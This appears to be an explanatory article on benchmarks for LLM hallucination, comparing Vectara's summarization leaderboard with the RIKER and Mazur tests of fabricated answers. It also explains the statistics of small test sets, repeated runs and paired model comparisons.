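Vectara, a company that sells software for searching documents and detecting hallucinations, runs one of the best-known hallucination leaderboards, which tests models on summarizing documents rather than answering questions about them. In the current version, each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to medicine. Vectara's own commercial detector scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

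When the new version launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher for longer articles and for technical ones, such as electronics manuals.

The leaderboard also reports how often each model wrote a summary, and its main chart leaves out models that summarized fewer than 95% of the articles. This prevents a model from reaching the top by skipping the hard ones. But every article can be summarized, so the test does not measure whether a model detects that an answer is missing. The prompt also includes an instruction not to infer anything, so the results are weak evidence about questions that require inference.

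Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject, as its announcement ends by offering its detector and a correction tool. That does not make the ranking wrong, but the announcement gives no error rates for the detector. If the detector wrongly flags even 3% of good summaries, most of the leading model's 3.3% hallucination rate could be false alarms. Differences in summary length could also explain part of the gap between models.

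Vectara has a second leaderboard that is closer to document-grounded question answering. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, an LLM judge that Vectara's researchers developed because existing hallucination detectors had weaknesses. FaithJudge uses human-marked examples of hallucinations to grade answers to questions, summaries, and text written from structured data.

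### Why the rankings disagree

These tests should not be combined into a single ranking. IBM's Granite 4 was close to the top of Vectara's summarization leaderboard, but all three Granite 4 models in the 2026 RIKER study fabricated answers to more than 40% of probes at 32K tokens. Both results could be right, because summarizing an article requires a model to stay close to a text that contains what it needs, while a RIKER probe requires it to recognize that the information asked for is missing.

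Two tests of missing answers can also rank the same models differently. On Mazur's questions, Llama 3.1 405B fabricated answers 14.4% of the time and Qwen 2.5 72B 32.2%. In RIKER at 32K, Llama had the higher rate, 26.51% against 21.43%. Mazur's questions are deliberately misleading, whereas many of RIKER's are ordinary questions about a name that does not appear in the documents.

The effect of reasoning also seems to depend on the task. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4's fabrication rate on Mazur's test fell from 5.4% to 2.5%, while several reasoning models did badly on Vectara's summarization test. The ranking of models differs again on FACTS Grounding, which tests long answers. A developer should therefore rely most on the test that resembles the intended use, and then repeat it on their own documents.

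### How many questions are enough

A model that fabricates nothing on 100 unanswerable questions could still have a true fabrication rate of almost 3%. If the true rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no fabrications in *n* questions is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model with a true error rate of 3% has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, chance of a perfect score on 100 questions. By a common convention, a perfect score is compatible with any error rate that would produce one at least 5% of the time. For *n* questions, the highest such rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 questions and 1% for 300. Claude Fable 5's perfect score on 204 questions is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

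Repeating questions provides less evidence than adding new ones. GLM 4.5's perfect result in the 2025 study came from about 11 probes, each run eight times. If the 88 responses were independent, the upper limit on the true error rate would be 3.3%. But a model that handles a question correctly once will often do so again. If all eight runs of each probe gave the same result, there would be only 11 independent observations, and the true error rate could be as high as 24%.

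Most cases lie between these extremes. For *n* questions with *m* runs each, the number of independent responses that would give the same precision is approximately:

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two runs of the same question, which is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Running 126 questions eight times each gives 1,008 responses. These are equivalent to 1,008 independent responses if *r* is 0, 224 if it is 0.5 and 126 if it is 1.

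GLM 4.5's rate of 1.19% is 12 fabrications in those 1,008 responses. They could have come from 12 different questions or from only two. If they came from two, another set of 126 questions might easily contain no such questions or five of them. The choice of questions mattered in the 600-probe test, where Qwen3 235B fabricated answers to 11.2% of the probes in one set and 18.5% in another, even though each figure averages eight runs.

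Repeated runs show whether a model gives different answers to the same question, and they reduce the random variation that comes with higher temperatures. But a tester who can collect 800 responses will usually learn more about the fabrication rate from 800 questions than from 100 questions asked eight times.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

The 2026 study includes five models whose lowest rates at 32K were between 5% and 7.04%. With 126 probes, a measured rate of 7% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points if repeated runs mostly agree, so the true order of those five models could be almost anything. Telling a true rate of 5% from one of 7% would take about 2,200 questions per model, assuming each model gets different questions and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

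Giving both models the same questions can reduce that number, because some questions are harder than others for every model. A paired test uses only the questions on which one model fabricates and the other abstains, and checks whether one model produced most of those fabrications.

Suppose two models answer the same 200 unanswerable questions, and Model A fabricates 20 answers while Model B fabricates 10. The table shows how the result of a paired test depends on the number of questions on which both models fabricated an answer. The p-value is the chance that the questions on which only one model fabricated would split at least this unevenly if both models were equally likely to be the one that did.

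| Both fabricate | Only A fabricates | Only B fabricates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 9 | 0.087 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |

In every row, A's fabrication rate is 10% and B's is 5%. A comparison that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.056 each time, which leaves it uncertain whether A is worse. In the last row, B never fabricates where A abstains, and the evidence that A is worse is much stronger. In the first row, the two models fail on mostly different questions, so pairing does not help.

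Pairing would also reduce the number of questions needed to distinguish a 5% fabrication rate from a 7% rate. If both models fabricated answers to the same 4% of questions, about 800 questions would be enough. If a test runs each question several times, the tester should average each model's results on each question before comparing the models. Otherwise, eight runs of one question would count as eight separate pieces of evidence.

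Readers cannot do a paired comparison from published averages, because averages do not show which questions each model got wrong. Roig plans to release the raw responses from RIKER, which would allow paired comparisons of those 35 models.
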